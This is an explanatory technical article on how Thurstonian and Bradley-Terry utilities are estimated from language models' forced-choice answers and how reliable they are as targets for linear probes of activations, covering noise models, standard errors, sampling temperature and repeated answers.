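# How reliable are Thurstonian utilities as training targets for probes of language model activations?

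## From forced choices to a probe score

A Thurstonian utility is a number that represents how strongly a language model favours an option, such as a task it might do or an event it might read about. Researchers estimate utilities by having the model choose between two options at a time, many thousands of times, and then finding the numbers that best account for its choices. The method is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who developed the underlying model of noisy comparison in the 1920s. More recently, researchers have begun to use these utilities as training targets for a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a value from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. If the probe predicts the utilities of options it wasn't trained on, then the activations carry information about what the model will choose.

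For research on AI preferences, such a probe offers a way to estimate a preference without putting the choice to the model. It also bears on AI welfare. As Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, explain, some theories of consciousness treat internal representations of how good or bad something is as necessary, though not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. (They add that their experiments do not test whether language models have any such experiences.)

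All of this depends on the utilities, and the utilities are estimates with errors of their own.

### One pair, followed from answer to prediction

This example uses two outcomes from the list that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) put to language models in *Utility Engineering*: "You receive a kayak" and "You receive a cloud storage account with 10 terabytes of space." The counts and measurements that follow are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

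Researchers present the two texts as Option A and Option B using fixed wording, called the template, and tell the model to respond with only the letter. This is a forced choice because the prompt doesn't allow the model to decline or call the options equal. A language model usually picks its words by a weighted random draw, so researchers repeat the prompt because it can produce "A" one time and "B" the next. Suppose the model picks the kayak 9 times out of 10 when the kayak is Option A, and 6 times out of 10 when the kayak is Option B. Over both orders, it has picked the kayak 15 times out of 20, a choice frequency of 0.75.

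The next step turns frequencies into utilities. A utility here is a number assigned to each option so that options with higher numbers tend to win. It does not measure pleasure or imply utilitarian ethics. A Thurstonian model converts the gap between two utilities into a probability of winning. In its simplest version, a win rate of 75% corresponds to a gap of about 0.67. A single pair determines only the gap between its two options, so a computer estimates the individual utilities by fitting all the pairs together. The kayak is also compared with a horse, ten dollars and an apartment in New York, and the computer adjusts every utility until the predicted frequencies are as close as possible to the observed ones. Suppose the result is 0.40 for the kayak and −0.27 for the storage account. These fitted utilities are written μ̂ to distinguish them from the true values μ that they estimate. Their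 zero point and unit are arbitrary, so 0.40 is meaningful only in relation to other utilities from the same fit.

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with openly available weights, the vector has 5,376 entries. The researcher now gives the model the kayak text with no rival option and no question about preference, and records the vector at one chosen token and layer. For illustration, we'll treat this vector as having only three entries, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3.

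A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

prediction = w·x + b

Here x is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a constant of 0.02, the prediction for the kayak is 0.36 − 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.31. The probe uses the same weights for every option.

| Outcome | Chosen, out of 20 | Fitted utility μ̂ (the label) | Activation vector x | Probe prediction |
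|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak | 15 | 0.40 | 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Cloud storage | 5 | −0.27 | −0.4, 0.6, −1.0 | −0.08 |

The probe misses both labels, by 0.09 and 0.19, but puts the two outcomes in the right order.

The weights come from ridge regression, which looks for the w and b that make this sum as small as possible over all the training options:

Σ (μ̂ − w·x − b)² + α‖w‖²

The left-hand term is the squared distance between label and prediction. The right-hand term penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Gilg and colleagues train on 4,000 tasks, while a Gemma vector has 5,376 entries, so the probe has more weights than training examples. Without a penalty, it could in general reproduce every training label exactly, including any measurement error, and it would then do worse on new tasks. Researchers choose α by trying several values on a validation set of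 options held out from training.

### Two ways to score a probe

Most of the scores in this literature are Pearson correlations. The Pearson correlation r measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their own means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Adding a constant to all the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change r, which suits utilities because their zero and unit are arbitrary. The square of r is the share of the variance in the labels that a linear function of the predictions explains, so an r of 0.86 corresponds to about 74%.

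A probe can get a fairly high r just by separating a group of strongly disliked tasks from the rest, even if it orders the remaining tasks badly. So r is not quite a measure of ranking, though people sometimes describe it that way.

Choice accuracy is closer to behaviour, since it is the share of pairs in which the model chose the item with the higher score. Guessing would score 50%. The scores can be a probe's predictions or the fitted utilities themselves. If they are the utilities, choice accuracy measures how well they summarise the choices. The result also depends on how each pair's answers are counted. Mazeika and colleagues reduce them to a single winner before scoring, and by that rule the probe gets the kayak pair right. Scored against the 20 separate answers, the same prediction would be right 15 times, the most possible for any predictor that must name one favourite for the pair.

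### The two studies behind most of the evidence

*Utility Engineering* came out in February 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS 2025. Its main experiments use 23 models, 18 open and 5 proprietary, and 500 short texts about possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to an asteroid striking the Earth. Mazeika and colleagues showed each model these texts in pairs and asked which state of the world it would prefer. In most experiments, they sampled ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. They presented each pair in both orders, so they collected 20 answers per pair.

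Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues start from a random set in which each outcome is compared with two others, fit the utilities, and then add pairs in batches, favouring pairs whose outcomes have similar current utilities and few comparisons so far. The fit uses 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total. The published counts imply that each outcome takes part in about 36 pairs on average, and that each model gives roughly 179,000 answers if every pair received its full 20. The fit estimates 1,000 numbers from these answers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They test the fit on other pairs, drawn at random.

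Their probes take the activations for a single outcome and output a mean and a variance. They train the probes on the recorded choices, so the probes in effect replace the table of fitted utilities. They judge the probes by how accurately they predict choices.

Gilg and colleagues (May 2026) first fit a utility to every task and then, in a separate stage, train a ridge probe to predict it. The fitted utility is the probe's label, so any error in it affects both training and testing. The question of whether the targets are reliable applies most directly to this design.

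Their options are tasks, not states of the world: 6,000 prompts of the kind a user might send. They come from five public collections:

- WildChat, real conversations with ChatGPT
- Alpaca, short instructions
- MATH, competition problems
- BailBench, largely harmful requests
- STRESS-TEST, prompts that set values against each other

The first three collections each supply about a quarter of the tasks, BailBench a tenth and STRESS-TEST about 15%, judging by how many training tasks remain when the researchers remove each collection in turn. The model sees two tasks in random order and picks one. The researchers use 4,000 of the 6,000 tasks for training, 1,000 to choose the ridge penalty and 1,000 for the final test. For the test tasks, they collect choices and fit utilities in a separate run. The study covers Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers read Gemma's activations at the token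 that closes the user's turn and Qwen's at the last token before the reply begins.

An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes a larger set of tasks and a slightly different probe. It fits utilities to 10,000 tasks from about 15 comparisons per task, reads Gemma's activations at the start of the model's turn instead of the end of the user's, and tests the probe on 4,000 new tasks with a measurement run of their own, half of them for setting the penalty and half for the score. Its template tells the model to choose one task and complete it, and to begin by naming the choice. So the model commits itself to some work, where in *Utility Engineering* it only states which of two situations it would prefer. (It can still break the format, most obviously by refusing a harmful task.)

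In both studies, the activations come from one option at a time. The probe's score for a task depends only on that task's activations, so it cannot compare tasks. This point was made in reply to a reader of the earlier report, who thought the probe was picking up which of two tasks the model was about to talk about. The vector for the kayak, for example, contains nothing about the option it was paired with or whether it was listed as A or B. Errors from the choice prompt can therefore reach the probe only through the training labels.

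### Errors that change and errors that recur

Suppose a researcher repeats the kayak experiment and the kayak wins 13 times out of 20 instead of 15. The utility gap estimated from this pair alone drops from 0.67 to 0.39, though the model has not changed. This is random error, which varies each time someone repeats the measurement and shrinks as the number of answers grows.

Now suppose that the researcher only ever lists the kayak as Option A. In the example the kayak wins 90% of the time from that position, which implies a gap of 1.28, almost twice the figure from both orders together. Tomorrow's repetition will again give something near 90%. More answers will only pin down the wrong number more precisely. An error that recurs in this way is systematic. The two kinds can stand side by side in one expression:

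μ̂ = μ + s + e

where s is the systematic error in an item's utility and e the random error.

Reliability is the share of the variance in the labels that would recur if the measurement were repeated. If e is unrelated to the other two terms, this share is the variance of μ + s divided by the variance of μ̂, and it lies between 0 and 1. The numerator includes the systematic error s because a bias that recurs in every run is repeatable variance, so labels can be highly reliable and still wrong. Validity, a separate property, is whether the labels measure the preference they are meant to measure. It depends on how large s is and which items it favours.

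Whether an effect counts toward s or e depends on what changes between runs. If each run reshuffles the options, the effect of order on a given item varies from run to run and ends up mostly in e. If every run uses the same order, that effect is part of s. Likewise, if all the runs share one template, the effect of its wording recurs and looks like preference. A high correlation between two runs is therefore evidence about reliability only under the conditions that varied between them.

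In the earlier report, the probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.86 with the fitted utilities of new tasks, which a footnote describes as a noisy estimate of the model's preferences. If these labels are very noisy, 0.86 could be close to the best that any predictor can do, but if they have almost no noise, the quarter of the variance left unexplained is due to the probe. The labels may also contain a systematic error that the activations predict. For example, if the template biases choices toward long tasks and the activations encode length, part of the 0.86 comes from predicting that bias. Both reports test on a separate measurement run, which keeps the random errors in the training labels out of the test labels but doesn't remove a template bias, because it affects both sets of labels.

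## The noise model and the error in each fitted utility

To turn win rates into utilities, researchers need an assumption about why a language model doesn't choose the same way every time. Thurstone assumed in 1927 that an item's value varies from one occasion to the next, as a random draw around an average.

Call the kayak x and the cloud storage account y. The kayak's value is a draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μx and standard deviation σx. The storage account's value is a separate draw with mean μy and standard deviation σy. The higher draw wins, so the kayak wins whenever its draw minus the other is above zero. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal. Its mean is μx − μy and its variance is σx² + σy², because independent errors add up even in a subtraction. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

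P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ(0.67) is 0.75, which is where the kayak's gap of 0.67 came from. The draws are only a way to describe choice frequencies. Nobody observes them, and the formula can fit well even if nothing like them happens inside the language model.

### What the choices can and cannot fix

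Adding 5 to every mean doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities, and neither does doubling every mean and standard deviation. So no amount of choice data can determine the zero point or the unit, and researchers set both by convention. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a study of whether fitted utilities carry over to behaviour, centres the utilities on zero. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fix every σ at 1. The earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, uses P = Φ(μx − μy), which is equivalent to setting every σ at about 0.71. An 80% win rate therefore corresponds to a difference in means of 0.84 in the earlier report's units and 1.19 in those of Nutter and colleagues.

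Once σ is fixed, utilities are measured in units of the noise. If a language model keeps the same ranking but answers less consistently (because of a higher sampling temperature, for example), its fitted utilities move closer together. Nutter and colleagues track this with decisiveness, the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs. When they trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents to give it hidden behaviours, its decisiveness fell from 65% to 33%, which means the favoured option's average predicted chance of being chosen fell from 83% to 67%. The fit alone doesn't show whether the preferences became weaker or the answers became noisier.

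The noise model also affects how far apart the fitted utilities are. Mazeika and colleagues note that if a utility function only has to put preferred items higher, any transformation that keeps the order will do. The distances between items come from the win rates, which the noise model converts through an assumed curve. A probe trained on the utilities is trained to reproduce this spacing, and Pearson's r depends on it.

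To estimate the utilities, a computer usually looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This is a maximum-likelihood fit, and it maximizes

Σ [k log P + (n − k) log(1 − P)]

over all pairs, where x won k of the n answers for a pair and P is the formula's prediction. Confident mistakes are costly. One loss by an item with a predicted 80% chance of winning subtracts 1.6 from the total, and one loss by an item with a predicted 99% chance subtracts 4.6.

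### Three versions of the noise

Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate σ for each item, which allows for erratic items that win a little more than half the time against both strong and weak alternatives. Suppose ten dollars has a true mean of 0 and the kayak 0.8, each with a σ of 0.5, while the horse has a mean of 1.0 and a σ of 2. The kayak beats ten dollars 87% of the time and the horse beats it only 69% of the time, yet the horse wins 54% of its direct comparisons with the kayak. A model with a common σ, fitted only to the comparisons with ten dollars, would put the kayak at 1.13 and the horse at 0.49, in the wrong order. Separate variances can correct this if the horse is compared with items at several levels of utility, but they double the number of quantities to estimate.

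The earlier report and Nutter and colleagues use one variance for all items. This assumes that every item's utility is equally noisy, so a given gap between two utilities corresponds to the same win rate anywhere on the scale.

The third version replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μx − μy)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. It is the two-option case of a more general rule, described in *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data* (2026), in which each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. The utility is the logarithm of the weight. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, fit the Bradley-Terry model to the choices of 20 language models that had to carry out the task they picked. They report the results on the Elo scale used in chess, which multiplies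 the logistic utilities by about 174.

| Win rate | Gap, normal with P = Φ(μx − μy) | Gap, logistic | Logistic ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.41 | 1.60 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 2.20 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.60 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 6.91 | 2.24 |

For preference probabilities up to about 90%, the normal and logistic curves are nearly identical after a change of unit. Beyond that, the logistic version stretches the scale, so the most and least preferred items sit further from the rest. Ordinary amounts of data can hardly settle which version is right. If x beats y 90% of the time and y beats z 90% of the time, the normal version predicts that x beats z 99.5% of the time and the logistic version predicts 98.8%. In 20 answers comparing x and z, the expected number of losses for x is 0.1 under the normal version and 0.24 under the logistic version.

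In all three versions, the item with the higher mean wins more than half of the direct comparisons between two items, so the rankings agree when the data are plentiful and the noise model is right. With limited data, they can disagree. If every pair receives the same number of answers, a Bradley-Terry fit without a penalty ranks the items by their total wins. A normal fit gives more weight to surprising losses, because the influence of a single upset keeps growing with the gap between the two items, while in the logistic version it levels off.

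### The error in a gap

Take the simplest version, P = Φ(μx − μy), and a pair with n independent answers of which a share p went to x. The estimated gap d is the point at which Φ(d) equals p, and its standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) / φ(d)

where φ(d) is the height of the bell curve at d. Eight wins in ten give a gap of 0.84 with a standard error of 0.45. Two standard errors either way run from just below zero to about 1.75, so ten answers barely establish which item the language model prefers. Nine wins in ten give 1.28, with a standard error of 0.54. One answer out of ten has moved the estimate by 0.44, and halving either standard error would take four times as many answers.

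When one option beats another in all ten comparisons, there is no finite estimate of the utility gap between them, because a larger gap always makes that result more probable. The probability of ten straight wins is 0.18 if the gap is 1, 0.79 if it is 2 and 0.99 if it is 3. Small gaps are implausible, since a gap below 0.65 would produce ten straight wins less than one time in twenty, but the result puts no upper limit on the gap.

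Comparisons with other items can limit the fitted gap between two items even when one always beats the other. Suppose the New York apartment beats ten dollars in all ten comparisons, but beats the kayak in only eight of ten, and the kayak beats ten dollars in eight of ten. The maximum-likelihood fit places the apartment 0.97 above the kayak and the kayak 0.97 above ten dollars, so the gap between the apartment and ten dollars is 1.94. The general condition for a finite fit is that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. This condition fails if any item has never lost or never won.

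Because the items share information in this way, an item's fitted utility also depends on comparisons between other items. Gilg and colleagues refitted their utilities five times, each time leaving out one of the five source collections and every comparison that involved its tasks. The correlation between the remaining tasks' new and original utilities ranged from 0.931 (without Alpaca) to 0.990 (without BailBench). These correlations should be higher than the correlation between two separate measurement runs of the same size, because each refit shares all the surviving comparisons, and therefore most of its random error, with the original fit.

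### Extreme items

Researchers can keep an undefeated item's utility finite by adding a penalty to the fit or imaginary comparisons to the data. Wang and colleagues use a penalty that grows with the square of each utility, which has the same effect as a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data, that very large utilities are unlikely. In a related fit of how often a language model chooses the shorter version of a task, they add equal numbers of imaginary wins and losses.

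These methods all give a finite gap, but its size depends on the method and its settings. For the pair with ten straight wins, adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss makes the record 11 out of 12 and the gap 1.38. A normal prior on the gap, centred on zero, gives 1.47 if its standard deviation is 1 and 2.04 if it is 2. Without a penalty, the fitting program still returns a finite utility for an undefeated item because the search stops after a set number of steps, but the value depends on how many steps were allowed.

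Unreadable answers can have the same effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts each one as half a vote for each option, so ten wins and two unreadable answers also make 11 out of 12. This is reasonable if the language model was undecided, but if it refused because one of the tasks was harmful, the half votes move a strongly disliked task's fitted utility towards the middle. When the earlier report's procedure was repeated on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refusal rates reached about 35% for harmful requests. The report suggests that this probably distorted the fitted utilities for safety-related topics.

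Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step that adds labels for pairs the model was never asked to compare. It labels the predicted winner wherever the predicted probability is high enough, then fits the utilities again. These labels are not new choices by the model. If they are treated as certain wins, they push the utilities further apart, and any standard error that counts them as answers will be too small.

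Items near the ends of the scale have larger errors even when they do lose occasionally. A contest between equals can easily go either way, so each answer helps to locate the item. When one side nearly always wins, another win adds little. The earlier report gives about 15 comparisons per task. If each comparison is one independent answer, and the rivals' utilities are already known exactly, the formula gives these standard errors for a task's utility:

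| Distance from the rivals | Standard error from 15 answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 2.1 |

The rivals' utilities also have errors, so the real standard errors would be larger. Choosing pairs with similar utilities reduces the error in the middle of the scale, but the most and least preferred tasks have neighbours on only one side. *Utility Engineering* collects far more answers per item. With 36 pairs per item and 20 answers per pair, the same calculation at a distance of 1 gives a standard error of about 0.06, again if the answers are independent.

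Selection also has an effect, since items reach the top of a fitted list partly because they are preferred and partly because their errors happened to be positive. When Gilg and colleagues list the three most and least preferred tasks of each persona, they try to keep out outliers caused by noise in the fit by considering only tasks whose σ is below the median, which they describe as the better-measured half. However, σ in the Thurstonian formula is the spread of an item's draws, which is different from the standard error of μ̂. Collecting more answers shrinks that standard error, but it improves the estimate of σ without reducing σ.

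The ridge probe's training formula contains neither quantity and weights every task equally, so a label with a standard error of 2 counts as much as one with a standard error of 0.3. A researcher could give the less certain labels less weight, but would need the standard errors.

### Patterns that look like noise

Everything so far assumes that the noise model is right. If it is wrong, some of the behaviour that the fit treats as random may be systematic.

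Cycles are the plainest case. Suppose x beats y eight times out of ten, y beats z eight times out of ten and z beats x eight times out of ten. No set of utilities can reproduce this. The best fit makes all three equal and predicts 50% for every pair, as if the choices were coin tosses. Nutter and colleagues calculate how often independent answers to the three pairs would form a cycle:

p(x over y) · p(y over z) · p(z over x) + the same product with each p replaced by 1 − p

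In this example, the three answers form a cycle 52% of the time, compared with 25% for real coin tosses, so the difference is visible in the raw choices but not in the utilities. A few cycles are not evidence against the noise model, though, because even if x, y and z really lie 0.84 apart on a single scale, about 7% of triples of answers will form a cycle by chance. Mazeika and colleagues find cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for their largest models, so cycles are probably a small part of the problem for those models.

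The derivation also assumed that the two draws are independent, but the draws for similar items may rise and fall together. Consider two sums of money whose utilities are 0.5 apart. If their draws were independent, the larger sum would win 69% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, most of the variation cancels out and the larger sum wins 94% of the time. A fit that assumes independence must either widen the gap between the two sums, which distorts their positions relative to other items, or underestimate how often the larger sum wins. Thurstone's general equation included a correlation for each pair, but the versions used for language models drop it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice in economics, describes a wider family of models that divide the utility difference by a term specific to each pair. Giving each item its own variance only partly solves the problem,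 because √(σx² + σy²) depends on the items' separate variances and not on how similar the items are.

The choices may also come from several contexts with different utilities. Suppose the gap between x and y is 2 with one wording and −1 with another. If half the answers come from each, x wins 57% of the time, which converts to a gap of 0.17. That matches neither context's gap nor their average of 0.5. Collecting more answers would shrink the standard error, but the estimate would stay near 0.17. The two orders of presenting a pair can act as contexts in this way, and Wang and colleagues include a term for position in their fit.

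Mixing contexts can even produce cycles that no single context contains. Suppose choices always follow the ranking x, y, z in one context, y, z, x in a second and z, x, y in a third. When the three are pooled in equal shares, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each two-thirds of the time. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Cai and Zheng (2026) consider the same difficulty for people with different preferences in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, and argue that no single reward scale can capture the full diversity of those preferences.

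### Good predictions from imprecise utilities

Researchers usually check a fit by predicting held-out choices. This is a sensible test of whether a single scale describes the preferences, but a weak one of whether each utility is precise, because the utilities in most randomly chosen pairs are far enough apart that moderate errors don't change the predicted winner.

Held-out accuracy is a weak check on the error in each fitted utility. Suppose that 500 true utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, that the model chooses x over y with probability Φ(μx − μy), and that the fitted utilities have independent normal errors of equal size. This spread implies a decisiveness of 72%, between the 65% and 85% that Nutter and colleagues report for the unmodified Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. Perfect utilities would predict 86.0% of single answers on random pairs. With a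 standard error of 0.4 in every utility, accuracy would fall only to 83.8%, yet an error of 0.4 would move an item in the middle of the list past about 50 others. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests each of its fits on 459 to 701 held-out pairs. If each pair counts once, an accuracy near 84% has a standard error of 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, so a loss of 2.2 points would be hard to notice.

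Scoring against the favourite in each pair is more sensitive to errors in the utilities. In the same calculation, errors of 0.4 reduce agreement with the true favourites from 100% to 92%. But a score of 92% can have other causes. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each, and fitted utilities with separate variances. The scenario with the higher utility was the observed favourite in 92.79% of pairs. Each scenario appears in 1,430 answers, which would give a standard error of only about 0.04 under the assumptions of the earlier calculation (a common variance, independent answers and a typical distance of 1). Sampling error in the utilities is therefore unlikely to explain most of the roughly 740 mismatches. Near-ties, in which the wrong scenario can easily win a majority of ten answers, and failures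 of the noise model are more likely explanations.

Tests of nearby items are more demanding. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) presented language models with 100 ladders, each a series of seven graded outcomes. An ordered trend explained 93% of the variation on average, but a measure of strict step-by-step order averaged only 59.5%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* checks whether the fitted utility of saving more members of the same religion, species or country is higher than that of saving fewer. This check needs no further choices from the language model, but it only works for items whose correct order is obvious in advance, which is true of few tasks used to train probes.

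## Sampling temperature and repeated answers

The sampling temperature sets how randomly a language model chooses each word. Researchers choose the temperature, so fitted utilities would be poor training targets if they depended heavily on it. For one-letter answers, there is a mathematical reason to expect that they don't.

### From raw scores to utilities

Before it picks a token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Write zA and zB for the scores of the answers "A" and "B". At temperature T, each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Among replies that are either "A" or "B", the probability of "A" is therefore

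P(A) = exp(zA/T) / (exp(zA/T) + exp(zB/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(zA − zB)/T))

This rule is the Bradley-Terry curve with the gap between scores divided by T. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that it is equivalent to drawing a random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), multiplying it by T, adding it to the token's score, and choosing the token with the highest total. So this part of the noise comes from the sampling step, and its size is known.

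Suppose the score difference is the difference between the two items' utilities, with nothing added for position or wording. The choices then follow a Bradley-Terry model with every utility divided by T. Halving the temperature doubles all the fitted utilities, so the correlation between the old and new sets is exactly 1. The probe's r doesn't change, because ridge regression with a fixed penalty doubles every prediction when every label doubles.

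Temperature changes the spacing of Thurstonian utilities a little, mostly at the extremes, even with unlimited answers, because the normal curve has thinner tails than the logistic curve. At T = 1, score differences of 3 and 6 convert to normal gaps of 1.67 and 2.81, a ratio of 1.68. At T = 2, they convert to 0.91 and 1.67, a ratio of 1.84.

### Where the rule breaks down

At T = 0, the model always gives the answer with the higher score. Score differences of 0.1 and 10 both produce ten identical answers, so the choices contain only a ranking. If a researcher asks about every pair and the answers follow one ranking, an item's number of wins gives only its rank. For normally distributed utilities, the correlation between utility and rank is 0.977, so a comparison between T = 0 and T = 1 could show close agreement even though the T = 0 choices contain no information about distances. The correlation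 would fall to about 0.52 if a tenth of the items, such as a group of harmful requests, were so far below the rest that the other differences hardly mattered.

Some software also truncates the distribution before sampling. Top-p truncation keeps only the most likely tokens, stopping once their total probability reaches p. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) notes that sampling uses the full distribution only if this setting is off. With p at 0.95, an answer with a probability of 0.953 becomes certain, as if the temperature were zero for that pair.

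Reasoning before the choice is a bigger complication, because temperature then affects every word of the reasoning. The probability of choosing A becomes an average over all the texts the model might have written:

P(A) = Σ P(text) · P(A given text)

Suppose that a model writes some text before choosing, and that 70% of the possible texts lead firmly to A and 30% lead firmly to B. The choice probability is about 0.7, but it doesn't come from a single pair of raw scores, and changing the temperature need not rescale the utilities. At T = 0, the model would write the same text and give the same answer every time. Free text after the choice doesn't cause this problem, as when a model names its chosen task before starting the work.

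### Tests of temperature and sample size

Mazeika and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99, as expected from the derivation. Correlation doesn't measure scale, so the utilities could still have shrunk as the temperature rose. The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the temperature, at least for GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024 and answered with a single letter, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason before answering.

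A more recent test, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), did include reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B, another 2024 model, compared 15 countries on traits such as "better vibes" and could write up to 768 tokens before choosing. The paper varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and found a significant change in 8 of 150 comparisons. That is about 5%, roughly what a test at the 5% level would give if temperature had no effect. Rewording the prompt produced significant changes in 10% of comparisons.

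*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, covers eleven models and finds no significant difference between temperature 0 and the temperatures their vendors recommend. This is limited evidence about utilities, because the benchmark summarises each model's answers as positions on two broad axes, where changes in individual answers can cancel out. In the same benchmark, choices made with and without reasoning agree on 90% to 97% of items, so reasoning can change up to a tenth of choices, which might matter for closely matched items.

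Temperature has a clearer effect when the answer is a long text. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked language models to write out a probability for each of 300 possible destination airports. They compared the five most likely destinations between repeats, dividing the number of destinations in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.93 at a temperature of 0.2 and 0.81 at 1.0. A few repeats were enough to identify the most likely destinations but not to settle the unlikely ones.

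Temperature therefore looks like a minor source of error for short answers. But none of these newer studies fits utilities to a 2026 model at several temperatures, which would be the most direct test for current probes.

### Ten answers or one probability

The number of answers matters because strong preferences produce so few surprises. Take two pairs with score differences of 3 and 6. At temperature 1, the favoured option wins with probability 0.953 in one pair and 0.998 in the other. Ten answers are unanimous about 62% of the time for the smaller difference and 98% of the time for the larger. In 60% of such experiments both pairs come out ten to nil, and nothing in their answers shows that one preference is twice as strong. (The sizes of both fitted gaps then depend on the items' other comparisons or on a penalty.)

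Raising the temperature can help. At T = 2, the two probabilities are 0.818 and 0.953, and the chances of a unanimous result are 13% and 62%. One answer about the pair with the larger difference now carries about four and a half times as much Fisher information as before. But one answer about two equally attractive items carries only a quarter as much as before, so no single temperature is best for every pair. A high temperature also makes replies other than "A" or "B" more likely.

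Reading the probabilities directly is a better solution where the software allows it, because it takes one pass through the model and has no sampling error. A probability of 0.953 gives a score difference of 3, and 0.9975 gives 6. Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities for open models and use repeated answers for proprietary ones, whose scores they cannot see. Nutter and colleagues also use this method, dividing the probability of one answer by the total for both, and fit their Thurstonian utilities to 12,500 comparisons of 500 items. Each fit in *Utility Engineering* took about 14 times as many sampled answers as this fit had comparisons.

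That division can hide how little of the probability the two letters shared. If the model was about to write something else, such as a refusal or an introductory phrase, their ratio may not reflect what it would eventually choose. Nutter and colleagues checked for this with questions about whether people, companies and objects are real. For more than half of their seven question wordings, the two expected words typically had less than 5% of the probability between them. They then sampled full replies and had another language model classify them. Across 72 group averages, the results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.974.

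The sizes of the differences were less stable. Switching to sampled replies widened the gap in belief between real and made-up things by 9 points in one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B and by 19 in another. The check offers only indirect support for preference labels, because it covered beliefs and because averages can hide disagreement about single items. Adding up the probabilities of the permitted answers is an easy precaution, and Buchanan and Foster report that total as one of their tests of rational choice.

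Reading probabilities also doesn't help much if the model reasons before answering. In the example where 70% of texts lead to A, the probability of "A" at the end of any one text would be close to 0 or 1, so the researcher would still have to sample many texts.

### Why identical answers are not reliable utilities

Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness of sampling, but not the effects of the wording, the order of the options or an unusual interaction between two particular items. Exact token probabilities have the same limitation, since they describe the model's answer to one prompt.

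Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models at temperature 0 which of two films they preferred. When they put the same comparison to a model ten times, 95.9% to 100% of its answers matched its majority answer, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was perfectly consistent in 400 calls.

They also ran the measurement five times, with 4,000 comparisons of 200 films in each run. Haiku's rankings from different runs had an average rank correlation of 0.831, the lowest of the eight models. GPT-5.4 Nano had the highest, at 0.925, even though its repeated answers sometimes differed. Random sampling can hardly explain Haiku's disagreement between runs. More likely, the rankings differed because the runs varied in which films were compared and which film was presented first. Each run covered at most about a fifth of the 19,900 possible pairs.

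Ten identical answers at temperature 0 should count as one observation. Entering them as ten independent wins makes the calculated standard error too small by a factor of about three.

### Repeats, new pairs or new wordings

Suppose that a researcher can afford 200 answers about each item. They could ask about 20 pairs ten times each or about 200 pairs once each. If the rivals' utilities are already known, the variance of the error in an item's utility is roughly

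ω²/w + δ²/m + s²/(m·n)

for w wordings, m pairs and n answers per pair. Here s is the sampling error of one answer, δ is the typical size of a deviation peculiar to one pair, and ω is the typical shift that a wording gives to an item. The budget fixes m·n, so the last term is the same however the researcher divides the answers. New pairs shrink the middle term and repeats don't.

This example uses s = 1.43, the value for a pair with an 80% win rate, and invented values of δ = 0.5 and ω = 0.3. The calculation treats all the deviations as independent.

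| Pairs per item | Answers per pair | Wordings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |

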